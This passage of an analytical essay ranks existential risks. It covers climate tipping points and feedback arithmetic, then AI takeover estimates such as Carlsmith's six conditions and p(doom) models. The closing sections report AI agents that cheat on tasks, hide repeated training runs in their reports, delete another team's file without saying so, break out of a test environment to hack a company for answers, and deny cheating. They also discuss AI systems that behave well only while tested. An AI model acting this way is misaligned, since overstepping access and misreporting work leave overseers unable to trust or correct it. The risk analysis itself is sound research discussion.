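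A ranking should therefore not use the published dates. Even a sound 95% interval of this kind would not mean a 95% chance of collapse by 2109, because the calculation assumes that the circulation will tip and estimates only when. Nor is the method's failure evidence that the circulation is safe. Ranking the danger still requires a probability that the circulation tips at all, and for now that has to come from physical models and judgement.

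### Thresholds in societies and in AI

Early-warning signals work best when a system has a steady state, the pressure on it changes slowly, and there is a long record of measurements. The thermoacoustic device meets these conditions, and experimenters could also run it repeatedly. An arms race or the AI industry meets almost none of them. Both change quickly and neither can be rerun, so the absence of a warning signal would not show that an abrupt change is unlikely.

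Tipping by speed seems a more useful idea here. Regulators may be able to keep up with a technology if it changes over decades but not if it changes over months. But this remains an analogy until somebody can measure how fast regulators adapt.

In *Calling the Odds on Doomsday* (2026), the environmentalist Jonathon Porritt asks when AI development becomes irreversible, and whether that point is artificial general intelligence. Fast growth alone does not create such a point. If a system's abilities double every year, a graph of them will look flat and then steep, but where the bend appears depends only on the scale of the axes. The growth may also stop as soon as people stop paying for it.

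A real threshold requires a feedback that dies out below some level and sustains itself above it. AI speeding up AI research is the usual candidate for such a feedback. The change is irreversible only if something also prevents people from restoring the earlier situation, which depends on more than how intelligent the AI is. People could still reverse the arrival of a very capable AI if they could switch it off and manage without it. A weaker AI might be permanent if it had copied itself onto thousands of untraceable computers.

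Some changes are irreversible without crossing a threshold. Once researchers publish a method for building a dangerous system, nobody can make it secret again, but each publication may add only a little to the danger.

### Four properties that people confuse

People often use "tipping point" to mean that a change is abrupt, irreversible, unpredictable and severe all at once. These properties can come apart:

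| Example | Abrupt? | Irreversible? | Unpredictable? | Severe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A city-wide power cut | Yes | No | Often | Usually not |
| An ice sheet that melts over many centuries | No | In practice, yes | Partly | Yes |
| The health burden of obesity | No | No | No | Yes |
| A huge asteroid on a known collision course | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Severity should raise a danger's rank because it raises the expected loss. Irreversibility should too, because a permanent loss is larger than the same loss lasting a century, and because nobody gets a second attempt at preventing it. In the 2026 experiment by van Westen and colleagues, the collapsed circulation stayed very weak for about 300 years, and it might have recovered later. People living in those centuries would suffer whether or not it recovered, but a temporary collapse would not by itself permanently ruin humanity's prospects.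 If an estimate of severity already includes the permanent loss, irreversibility shouldn't count again.

Abruptness matters mainly because it leaves less time to respond. Suppose two dangers each have a 1% chance of starting and would do equal harm. If one develops slowly enough for people to stop it 40% of the time, its chance of doing the harm falls to 0.6%, while the abrupt one, which leaves no time to stop it, stays at 1%. The abrupt danger should rank higher, but a forecaster who estimates the chance of the final harm has already allowed for this, so moving it up again for being abrupt would count the same difference twice.

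Unpredictability is the weakest of the four reasons, because the lack of a reliable date for the Atlantic collapse doesn't make it any more likely. But without a reliable date, precautions that take decades to put in place have to start without waiting for a clear signal.

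## Could climate feedbacks cause an existential catastrophe?

Carbon dioxide would probably not cause an existential catastrophe without help. The worry is mostly about the feedbacks that its warming sets off.

If the carbon dioxide in the air doubled and nothing else changed, the Earth would warm by about 1.2 °C. The warmer planet would then radiate enough extra heat into space to balance the heat coming in. But warmer air also holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas, and melting ice uncovers darker land and sea that absorb more sunlight.

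Let f be the extra warming that these changes cause for each degree of warming. The first 1.2 °C causes another 1.2 × f, which causes another 1.2 × f², and so on. If f is less than 1, each round is smaller than the last and the total is finite:

warming = 1.2 + 1.2f + 1.2f² + … = 1.2 °C/(1 − f)

The total is 3 °C if f is 0.6, 4 °C if f is 0.7, 6 °C if f is 0.8 and 12 °C if f is 0.9. If f reached 1, the rounds would never shrink and the formula would give no finite answer.

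### Why the upper tail is long

Suppose scientists know only that f lies between 0.4 and 0.8, with every value in between equally likely. The middle value, 0.6, gives 3 °C. The lowest gives 2 °C and the highest gives 6 °C, so warming could be 1 °C below the middle estimate or 3 °C above it. There is a one in six chance that it exceeds 4.5 °C. If the range for f widens to 0.3–0.9, the middle estimate stays at 3 °C and the bottom falls only to 1.7 °C, but the top doubles to 12 °C. (The economist Martin Weitzman argued that a tail like this can dominate the expected cost of climate change.)

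The published estimates are lopsided in the same way. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports the UN climate panel's best estimate of 3 °C of warming for a doubling of atmospheric CO₂, with a "likely" range of 2.5–4 °C. It also gives an 18% chance that the true figure is above 4.5 °C. That looks high next to the range, because "likely" means a chance of at least 66%, which leaves at most 34% for all values below 2.5 °C or above 4 °C.

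These estimates leave out the slowest feedbacks. Ripple, Wolf and colleagues say in *The risk of a hothouse Earth trajectory* (February 2026) that doubling carbon dioxide might eventually cause about 8 °C of warming, once ice sheets and vegetation have fully responded. In the formula, that corresponds to an f of 0.85. In 2024, carbon dioxide stood at 422.5 parts per million (ppm), still only about 50% above its pre-industrial level.

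### Three meanings of "runaway"

People call at least three different things "runaway" warming, and only one of them would certainly kill everyone.

In a runaway greenhouse, water vapour traps so much heat that the planet can no longer shed more heat by getting hotter, so it keeps warming until the oceans have boiled away. Ord looked into this for *The Precipice*. In an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord cited a paper in *Nature* which found that no amount of carbon dioxide could cause a runaway greenhouse unless the sun were brighter or the Earth closer to it. Ord was less sure about a "moist greenhouse", which stops short of boiling the oceans but could add something like 40 °C. Ord said that this probably can't happen either, though some models suggest it might. Since 40 °C of warming would be as bad as boiling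 oceans for most purposes, ruling out a runaway greenhouse is reassuring only to the extent that the evidence also rules out a moist one.

An ordinary amplifying feedback has an f below 1, so it makes warming worse and then fades. Permafrost is a good example, because people often cite an Arctic "methane bomb" as a cause of runaway warming. The top three metres of frozen ground hold more than a trillion tonnes of carbon. The University of Exeter's *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* (2025), a review by 160 researchers, cites simulations in which thawing releases 0.3–0.7 billion tonnes of carbon a year, compared with about 10 billion from fossil fuels. A trillion tonnes of carbon causes very roughly 1.65 °C of warming, so a century of thaw at the higher rate would add about 0.1 °C. Sudden local collapses of icy ground, which the large climate models leave out, could raise these emissions by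 40% if people keep emitting heavily. Permafrost thaw is a serious problem for meeting climate targets, but it is far from a runaway.

The third meaning is a hothouse state that the Earth reaches through a chain of tipping points. Eos' *Earth's Climate May Go from Greenhouse to Hothouse* describes it as a world that stays about 5 °C warmer than in pre-industrial times. Ripple and colleagues distinguish this state, which may lie far in the future, from a hothouse *trajectory*, on which feedbacks commit the planet to much higher temperatures even if people later cut their emissions. The planet could be committed to this warming long before it happens.

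The word "runaway" adds to the confusion. *Don't panic* (Dessler, 2026), a guide to the runaway greenhouse, defines it by a threshold beyond which warming is "self-sustaining and unstoppable". Taken alone, that phrase would also fit a hothouse trajectory, although a runaway greenhouse would be hundreds of degrees hotter.

### Could tipping points add up to a hothouse?

Ripple and colleagues list 16 parts of the climate system that could tip, ten of which could add to global warming. In their example of how one could set off another, meltwater from Greenland weakens the Atlantic overturning circulation, which shifts the tropical rain belts. Parts of the Amazon then dry out and die, and the carbon from the dead forest warms the planet further. They also cite modelling in which even temporarily overshooting the temperature targets raises the risk of tipping by up to 72%. They give no probability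 for a hothouse trajectory and say the exact risk is uncertain.

The University of Exeter team assessed 20 interactions between tipping systems and judged that 15 make further tipping more likely, four make it less likely and one is unclear. But two of the stabilising interactions are in Ripple and colleagues' example. A weaker Atlantic circulation would cool Greenland and slow its melting, and would probably bring more rain to the southern and eastern Amazon while drying the north. The Exeter team concludes that the direct effect of warming matters more than the interactions, which take time to unfold.

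Ripple and colleagues expect current commitments to lead to about 2.8 °C of warming by 2100. Tropical forests hold about 470 billion tonnes of carbon, and the upper permafrost holds about a trillion. If all of it entered the air, it would add roughly 2.4 °C, for a total of about 5 °C. But at 0.7 billion tonnes a year, the permafrost would take more than 1,400 years to release its carbon, and nobody expects every tropical forest to disappear. This rough estimate leaves out the darkening of the surface as ice melts, and it treats all the carbon as carbon dioxide, although some would escape as methane. Still, a hothouse that depends on these two stores looks like a danger for later centuries.

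### The cloud decks

One proposed feedback, the breakup of stratocumulus clouds, could be much larger and faster. These sheets of low cloud cover about a fifth of the low-latitude oceans and reflect much of the sunlight that reaches them. In a 2019 simulation, the clouds broke up at about 1,300 ppm of carbon dioxide and the planet warmed by a further 8 °C (cited in Kemp and colleagues; ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins).

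The tops of these clouds lose heat upwards, and the cooled air sinks and stirs the layer beneath, which keeps the clouds supplied with moisture from the sea. With more greenhouse gas overhead, more heat comes back down, so the cloud tops cool less and the stirring weakens. When the clouds start to thin, more sunlight reaches the sea. The warmer sea puts more water vapour into the air, which further weakens the cooling at the cloud tops. Global climate models can't represent this properly because they divide the atmosphere into blocks tens of kilometres wide, while the turbulence happens over tens of metres. The simulation instead modelled one small patch of subtropical ocean in fine detail.

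The 8 °C can be checked by hand. Where these decks exist, they cut the sunlight that the Earth absorbs by about 110 watts per square metre, compared with about 10 for the scattered clouds that would replace them. They cover about 6.5% of the Earth's surface. If each extra watt per square metre, averaged over the globe, causes 1.2 °C of warming, then:

(110 − 10) × 6.5% × 1.2 ≈ 8 °C

The 1.2 in this sum comes from the more sensitive climate models and is unrelated to the 1.2 °C in the feedback formula. A climate that warms by 3 °C per doubling would have a value near 0.8, which gives about 5 °C.

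The change would also be hard to undo. In the basic version of the simulation, the clouds came back only when carbon dioxide fell below 300 ppm, well under today's level. The thresholds for losing and regaining the clouds both depend on how strongly air is assumed to sink over the subtropics, which the researchers had to set by hand. When they let the sinking weaken as the planet warmed, the clouds lasted until about 1,400 ppm and re-formed at 500 ppm in one version, and lasted until about 2,200 ppm and re-formed at 1,900 ppm in another.

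The atmospheric scientist Kerry Emanuel called the result a "plausible, but not yet proven" route to a tipping point (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, 2019). The Exeter team rates tropical clouds as *not* a tipping system, with medium confidence. But the team found no research since its 2023 report that tested this directly, so its rating reflects a lack of supporting evidence more than evidence against the idea.

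Warming would already have done severe damage before the clouds broke up. A level of 1,300 ppm is about 2.2 doublings of the pre-industrial level, so at 3 °C per doubling the planet would already have warmed by 6 to 7 °C. Losing the clouds would raise the total to nearly 15 °C. At the recent growth rate of about 2.6 ppm a year, carbon dioxide would take more than 300 years to reach 1,300 ppm. Other greenhouse gases also count towards the threshold, so it would be reached sooner, but reaching it within a century would take very high emissions.

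### Thresholds and timescales

The better-established tipping elements have lower thresholds, and most of them are slower. These are the Exeter team's estimates of how much warming since pre-industrial times could tip each one:

| Tipping element | Warming that could tip it | How long the change takes |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1–1.5 °C | Already under way |
| Sinking water south of Greenland (subpolar gyre) | 1.1–3.8 °C | Years to decades |
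| Atlantic overturning circulation | Uncertain | Decades to centuries |
| Amazon rainforest | 1.5–6 °C, lower with more deforestation | Decades or longer |
| Permafrost | No single global threshold | Centuries |
| Greenland ice sheet | 0.8–3.4 °C | 1,000–10,000 years |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1–3 °C | Centuries or longer |
| East Antarctic ice resting below sea level | 2–6 °C | Centuries or longer |
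| Rest of the East Antarctic ice sheet | 6–10 °C | Perhaps several millennia |

Five of the nine unfold over centuries or longer, and the Atlantic circulation might too. Warming has reached about 1.4 °C, which is above the central estimate for coral reefs (1.2 °C) and the lower ends of the ranges for Greenland, West Antarctica and the subpolar gyre. The team has high confidence that the ice sheets can tip under plausible conditions, which is not a forecast that they will.

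A tipping point with a low threshold is not necessarily an existential danger. Greenland holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 7 metres, but if it melted over 1,000 to 10,000 years, the sea would rise by 7 to 70 centimetres a century. West Antarctica could lose its ice faster. In one set of ice models, its retreat contributes to as much as 4.4 metres of sea-level rise by 2300 if emissions stay high. Many of the world's great cities would be lost, but their inhabitants would have generations to move, and it is hard to see how a rising sea could stop humanity from recovering.

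Changes in rainfall seem more dangerous because crops fail within a season. Global Tipping Points' *Earth System Tipping Point Risks* (2025), a summary on the report's website, ranks monsoon disruption first by the number of people ultimately at risk, ahead of the loss of ice sheets. It says that more than 3 billion people in South and Southeast Asia depend on vulnerable monsoons. Yet the evidence is weakest for this tipping point. The Exeter team has only low confidence that the West African monsoon can tip, and is unsure whether the Indian, East Asian or South American monsoons can.

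### The dispute over *Climate Endgame*

In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Kemp and colleagues call the possibility that climate change could cause worldwide collapse or extinction "a dangerously underexplored topic". Most research covers 1.5 °C or 2 °C of warming, partly because those are the international targets and partly because climate scientists prefer not to sound alarmist. One review of 2,143 papers on climate and health found that only 189 discussed extreme effects or wider breakdowns such as famine and conflict. When *Climate Endgame* came out, the UN climate panel had published 14 special reports, none about catastrophic climate change.

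On the other side, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill both think the direct risk of extinction is very low. The researcher John Halstead agrees. The main reason is that people live in many different climates. Heat that emptied the tropics would still leave cooler places where people could farm, and a cause of extinction has to reach everyone. This argument holds even for very large amounts of warming. Wiblin and colleagues mention models in which burning all the fossil fuel we are confident we can reach leads to 9–13 °C of warming by 2300. That would be an appalling disaster but would not obviously make every part of the Earth unliveable.

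Kemp and colleagues can accept most of this, because their case rests mainly on indirect routes to catastrophe, such as famine. In the four largest maize-producing regions, the yearly chance of losing more than a tenth of the harvest rises from 7% at 2 °C of warming to 86% at 4 °C. A tenth of the maize is a small share of the world's food, and trade and stored grain can cover one bad year. But at 4 °C, bad harvests would come nearly every year and run down stores, and governments often ban food exports just when other countries need them. Kemp and colleagues also point out that closely connected systems can fail together, as banks did in 2008.

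A second route to catastrophe is through weak states and war. About 30 million people now live in places where the average annual temperature is above 29 °C. Under fairly high emissions and population growth, about 2 billion would by 2070. Many of these places are in countries that are already unstable, and some have nuclear weapons or laboratories that handle the deadliest pathogens. This overlap suggests a risk, but it is based on today's measures of instability, and a state that is fragile now may not be in 2070. Kemp and colleagues themselves describe the link between climate and conflict as complicated.

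They also point out that climate change played a part in the fall of earlier societies and in all five great mass extinctions. The extinctions are a weak guide to this century because, as ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note, some involved several stresses acting together over thousands of years. Earlier societies were poorer and less able to bring in food from elsewhere, and Kemp and colleagues warn against drawing simple lessons from them.

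Governments might try to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, but this could create a more abrupt danger. If a war or another disaster stopped the spraying, the warming it had been masking would arrive quickly. Kemp and colleagues observe that spraying might therefore improve the most likely outcome while making the worst one worse.

Their most interesting suggestion is that a damaged climate could stop people from recovering from another catastrophe, a danger they call latent risk. In the earlier example, the survivors of a nuclear collapse had a 5% chance of never rebuilding. If a hotter climate with poorer harvests raised that to 10%, the existential risk from nuclear war would double from 0.1% to 0.2%, even though the climate did not help start the war. The critics' point about cool refuges is weaker here, because survivors without fuel, machinery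 or trade could not easily move to the best remaining land and farm it.

The two sides therefore disagree less about direct extinction than about how much weight to give these indirect routes. Ord estimates that wars between great powers account for more than one percentage point of existential risk over the next century. If climate stress were responsible for a tenth of that, it would add at least 0.1 percentage points, as much as his entire estimate of 1 in 1,000 for climate change. Nobody has good evidence for that share or any other, and a list that also had an entry for war would count this risk twice. Still, a low estimate for direct extinction does not rule out a larger indirect risk.

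Kemp and colleagues also argue that large uncertainties about dangerous surprises are a reason to prioritise them. This is a good argument for researching the worst cases, since the research costs little compared with the stakes, but a weaker one for ranking climate change highly.

### What would change climate's rank

Climate change's ranking may depend as much on the choice of threshold and period as on any discovery about the climate. The forecasting tournament's five-year limit excludes almost all slow catastrophes. Kemp and colleagues allow "years or decades", so a famine that killed a tenth of humanity over thirty years would count. A ranking that stops at 2100 also leaves out most of the possible warming. Under the highest of the standard emissions scenarios, the median estimate for 2300 is 9.6 °C, with a range of 6.6–14.1 °C. Under an intermediate scenario, the median is 3.3 °C.

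Of the possible physical findings, those about clouds could change climate change's rank the most. It should rank higher if finer global models also showed the cloud decks breaking up, especially at a carbon dioxide level that people might reach this century. It should rank lower if the decks survived in those models, or if emissions fell fast enough that carbon dioxide could not reach 1,300 ppm. Better evidence on f would also help, because ruling out values above 0.7 would remove most of the upper tail. On the human side, the most useful evidence would show whether several major harvests could fail together for years, and whether governments would keep trading food if they did.

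Ord estimates the same risk for climate change and nuclear war, so even a modest revision to either would put one above the other. Climate risk would have to be more than 33 times higher to pass engineered pandemics, and more than 100 times higher to pass AI. Faster melting in Greenland or more carbon from permafrost could hardly raise it that much. Proof of a cloud threshold within reach of current emissions might, as might strong evidence that warming makes nuclear war much more likely or recovery from it much harder.

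## What makes AI takeover hard to place in a ranking?

AI ranks above climate change on Ord's list because Ord puts its risk at 1 in 10, an estimate that isn't based on a physical model. One way to check it is to break the argument for a takeover into smaller claims and assign a probability to each.

### Carlsmith's six conditions

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) starts from the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. An AI system that makes plans will usually achieve its goals more easily with more money, more computers and nobody able to switch it off. If those goals conflict with human goals, it has a reason to take power from people, even though nobody gave it power as a goal.

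Carlsmith turns this into six conditions that would all have to hold by 2070. Each probability assumes that the conditions above it in the table hold. The last two columns show how the total changes if that probability alone moves by ten points.

| Condition | Probability | Total if 10 points lower | Total if 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: people can affordably build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
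| Incentive: there are strong reasons to build it | 80% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| Hard alignment: safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Serious power-seeking: some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
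| Catastrophe: the loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 4.6% | 5.4% (at 100%) |

The total is:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5.1%

The estimates for hard alignment and disempowerment affect the total most, because a ten-point change in a 40% estimate changes the total by a quarter, compared with an eighth for an 80% estimate. Both are also hard to estimate. Current training methods reward good behaviour without directly controlling a system's goals, which is a reason to expect alignment to be hard. But developers will be looking for signs of power-seeking, and Carlsmith thinks that training against the signs they can see might help a lot. Disempowerment is hard to estimate because an AI failure could do a trillion dollars of damage, about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, and still leave humans far from losing control of the world.

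No single ten-point change matters much, but someone who is more hopeful than Carlsmith about one condition is probably more hopeful about the others too. Lowering all six probabilities by ten points gives a total of 1.6%, while raising them all by ten points, capped at 100%, gives 12.7%. Ord puts engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, so AI would rank below them with the lower total and well above them with the higher one, although the two estimates cover different periods. Carlsmith's low and high inputs gave a range of roughly 1% to 40%. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

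### Do long chains give answers that are too low?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, argues that multiplying the probabilities of a series of conditions can make an outcome seem too unlikely, an error he calls the "multiple stage fallacy". People are reluctant to give any claim a very high probability, so every extra condition lowers the total, even if it is almost certain to hold. For example, ten conditions at 90% each give a total of about 35%.

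When people estimate the chance of each condition, they also find it hard to imagine that the earlier ones have come true. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and three things have to go wrong for a takeover. Each has an 80% chance of going wrong if control is hard and a 20% chance if it is easy. Someone who uses the average of 50% for each and multiplies gets 12.5%. The correct answer is the average of 0.8³ and 0.2³, which is 26%. The first failure is a sign that control is hard, so it should raise the estimates for the other two.

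Carlsmith discusses both problems and adds that a takeover could happen even if one of the conditions failed. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. A shorter version of the argument, with three conditions at 65%, 35% and 20%, also gives about 5%, but this is only a weak check because Carlsmith deliberately kept the two sets of answers consistent.

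Using fewer conditions can cause the opposite mistake, because someone who estimates the chance of a takeover in one step may forget how many separate things have to go wrong. Carlsmith also has a more general worry that the whole picture is "a very specific way things could go", and that such pictures of the future usually turn out to be wrong.

### Can people agree on a number and mean different things?

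Carlsmith admits that his conditions are not precise enough for a prediction market. The condition that alignment is hard, for instance, requires safe systems to be "much harder" to build than dangerous ones that are "superficially attractive" to use. Two people who both give this condition a 40% probability may have quite different situations in mind.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) shows how much the wording can matter. It restates Carlsmith's argument but replaces the premise that alignment is hard with the claim that some capable AI systems will develop goals that are misaligned with human goals. That claim is much easier to satisfy, so someone could reasonably give it 95% and still give Carlsmith's version 40%. Putting the 95% into Carlsmith's chain without lowering the later probabilities would raise the total from 5% to 12%, even though nobody had changed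 their mind. The review also replaces the 2070 deadline with "the not-too-distant future".

More precise conditions would help people find out where they disagree, but could also leave out some ways a takeover might happen. Carlsmith thinks the overall chance that humanity permanently loses power by 2070 is less ambiguous than the separate steps. If so, people should compare their overall estimates first, then use the steps to look for why they differ.

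### Other ways to arrange the argument

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use four probabilities:

- p₁: transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that does all economically valuable work better than people
- p₂: it takes over the most important decisions
- p₃: its goals are misaligned from the start
- p₄: its goals are good at first, but nobody can correct them if they later turn out to be wrong

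Their "takeover" is broader than Carlsmith's because it includes people willingly handing over decisions to keep up with competitors. The formula has two routes to disaster:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If every probability is 50%, the total is 12.5% + 6.25%, or about 19%. If alignment turned out to be easy, the risk in Carlsmith's chain would disappear, but with the extra route, reducing p₃ to zero lowers the total only to 12.5%, because an AI that starts with good goals may still go wrong later.

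The paper has nine scenarios, with totals ranging from 0.01% to 95%. These are four of them:

| Scenario | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned ASI Possible | 70% | 90% | 40% | 60% | 48% |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Radically Agnostic | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% |
| Nothing Ever Changes | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.38% |

Growiec and Prettner chose the inputs to match totals that well-known people or groups have given, such as the superforecasters' 0.38%. The inputs are illustrations, not those people's own estimates for each step, so the scenarios are not new evidence about the size of the risk. But they show that two people can agree on a total for different reasons. If transformative AI arrived next year, p₁ would become 100% for everyone. The "Radically Agnostic" total would double to about 38%, while "Machines of Loving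 Grace" would stay at 20%. Two people who rank AI in the same place today might then rank it differently.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, don't estimate any probabilities, so their analysis can't be compared with the scenarios number for number. They object to multiplying every factor together, because then a zero anywhere would make the whole risk zero. A person could use AI to cause a disaster even if the system did nothing on its own initiative. They prefer to describe each route to disaster separately and add up the risk like this:

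existential risk = P(catastrophe) × P(permanent loss, given the catastrophe) + P(permanent loss without a catastrophe)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI has a 10% chance of causing a worldwide catastrophe, that a fifth of such catastrophes do permanent damage, and that there is a 3% chance people lose control for good without any catastrophe. The total existential risk is 2% + 3%, or 5%. A forecasting question that counted only deaths, like those in the 2022 tournament, would leave out the 3%, which is more than half of the total.

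### Sudden takeover and gradual loss of control

In a sudden takeover, AI systems seize control, perhaps through cyberattacks or weapons. In a gradual one, companies and governments hand more and more decisions to AI until people can no longer take them back. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls these "decisive" and "accumulative" risks, and Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) call the slow process "gradual disempowerment".

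How much warning an AI takeover would give does not depend only on whether it is sudden or gradual. Carlsmith expects smaller failures before a very damaging one, and gives this as one reason serious power-seeking might never happen. But a system with long-term goals might behave well for years because openly seeking power would get it caught. The first clear sign could then come when it was already strong enough to succeed.

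A gradual loss of control would be visible for years, but there might never be an obvious moment to stop it. Each decision to hand more control to AI could make sense on its own. Growiec and Prettner argue that a company that insists on slow human decisions will lose business to one that doesn't. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how growing dependence on AI could make an off switch useless in practice. If banks, hospitals and supply chains all depended on a system, their managers might keep the legal right to switch it off but have no other way to keep services running. People could avoid this by keeping backup systems and enough staff who know how to work without the AI.

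A ranking that gives priority to sudden dangers would place a sudden AI takeover above a gradual one. This is right only if people would make good use of the extra time a gradual takeover gives them. If they had become so dependent on AI that they were no more likely to stop a gradual takeover than a sudden one, there would be no reason to rank the sudden one higher.

Dividing AI into two entries can also change its rank. If each version had a 2.5% chance, both would rank below Ord's 3.3% for engineered pandemics, while a single entry at 5% would rank above it. Some lists might leave out the gradual version because a takeover happens against human wishes, and in this case people would have agreed to every step and perhaps objected only to the result.

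How fast AI develops can also affect where it ranks over different periods. In March 2022, one commenter on Eevee (2022), *Is transformative AI the biggest existential risk?*, ranked nuclear war first for the next one to three years and AI first for years four to twenty. The commenter reasoned partly that AI is most dangerous if it develops too fast for people to control, whereas the ability to make dangerous viruses might spread slowly. For years 21 to 50, the commenter couldn't decide between AI and man-made pandemics, because people would have had longer to work on making AI safe.

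### Can AI do AI research?

The evidence since 2021 bears most directly on capability. METR, which tests AI for dangerous abilities, measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that AI can complete half the time. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) puts this time at about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by May 2026. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities needed for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

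If AI could do AI research without human help, each generation could build the next, and people might have very little time to respond to a problem. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test of this ability by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each got 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a new way of training AI. Epoch AI compared their results with a method that humans had recently invented, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen this method.

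Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training. Its gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their written reports hid or played down the repeats. Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data still couldn't match it, so finding the right idea was not the only obstacle.

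Other tests also found that AI still falls short on whole projects. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that most tests use narrow tasks where success is easy to check. Its two case studies instead gave AI agents the main question of an unpublished research paper, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' own authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the post concludes that they can't yet do open-ended research. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

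These results are good evidence that AI could not yet replace a research team in late 2026, but much weaker evidence against a takeover. Epoch AI's experiment used only one human invention for comparison, and its two main models were out of date before the results came out. AI can also speed up research a great deal while humans still choose the questions and check the answers. Carlsmith's argument doesn't require AI to improve itself. The capability condition has until 2070 to be met, and AI's ability to do twelve-hour tasks in 2026 makes that look more likely than it did in 2021.

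If we now treat both capability and incentive as certain and keep Carlsmith's other four numbers, the total is 9.9%. Moving all four down or up by ten percentage points gives a range of 4% to 19%. Even the low end is slightly above Ord's figure for engineered pandemics. Progress in AI has therefore strengthened the case for ranking AI takeover highly, but most of the remaining uncertainty is about how AI will behave and how people will respond.

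### How often AI agents misbehave

There is now some direct evidence of how AI agents behave. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, covering 20 models in 25 scenarios. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

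OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the most capable models. So cheating doesn't simply increase with ability, and developers can apparently do a lot to reduce it. This is a reason to lower the estimate for hard alignment somewhat. But if GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at the same rate in everyday use, it would still cheat in 8,000 of every million tasks. A model might also behave better when it recognises a test. And a takeover would need only one powerful system to go wrong, so the most careful developer's score is a poor guide to the total risk.

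Cheating on a task is also very different from seeking power, although some incidents have come closer. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. This is a small example of Carlsmith's mechanism, because the agents gained access nobody had given them as a means to another goal. But that goal was a better test score, which is very different from lasting control over people.

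Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about several incidents in 2026, in which its Claude models took harmful actions during cybersecurity exercises. It judged the actions misaligned but narrow. The models kept to the exercise, didn't work with other agents and didn't hide the evidence, and some tried to stop. More worryingly, when researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely but still went ahead.

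Other models have been less open about what they did. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five leading models all cheated when the UK's AI Security Institute tested them on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. If models also hide more serious misbehaviour, the smaller failures that Carlsmith expects may not give much warning.

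This evidence supports the claim that AI systems sometimes pursue a goal in ways their developers didn't want, and sometimes conceal that they are doing so. It is much less informative about power-seeking on the scale of a trillion dollars, and it hardly bears on disempowerment. Disempowerment depends on whether governments and companies could regain control after a very large failure, which nobody can test on a small scale with much confidence.

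### Two kinds of ignorance

Scientists are unsure how strongly climate feedbacks will amplify warming, but they know the basic physics and have long records to compare with their models. They can say which values of the feedback factor f would be dangerous and what evidence would rule those values out. For AI takeover, people don't agree on which conditions belong in the argument, let alone how likely each one is. Growiec and Prettner say there are "no historical precedents or even close analogies" from which to estimate the probabilities.

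Even the short record for nuclear war puts a rough limit on how high its yearly chance could plausibly have been. At 5% a year, for example, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for the 81 years since 1945 would have been less than 2%. In the discussion that Eevee started, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that nobody could make a similar argument about artificial general intelligence, because it did not exist yet.

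AI also differs from the climate because it can react to attempts to control it. Carlsmith contrasts a power-seeking AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. Unlike melting ice, a capable AI might behave differently when scientists measure it. A long run of good test results could therefore mean either that the AI is safe or that it has learned what the testers are looking for, and more data of the same kind would not settle the question.

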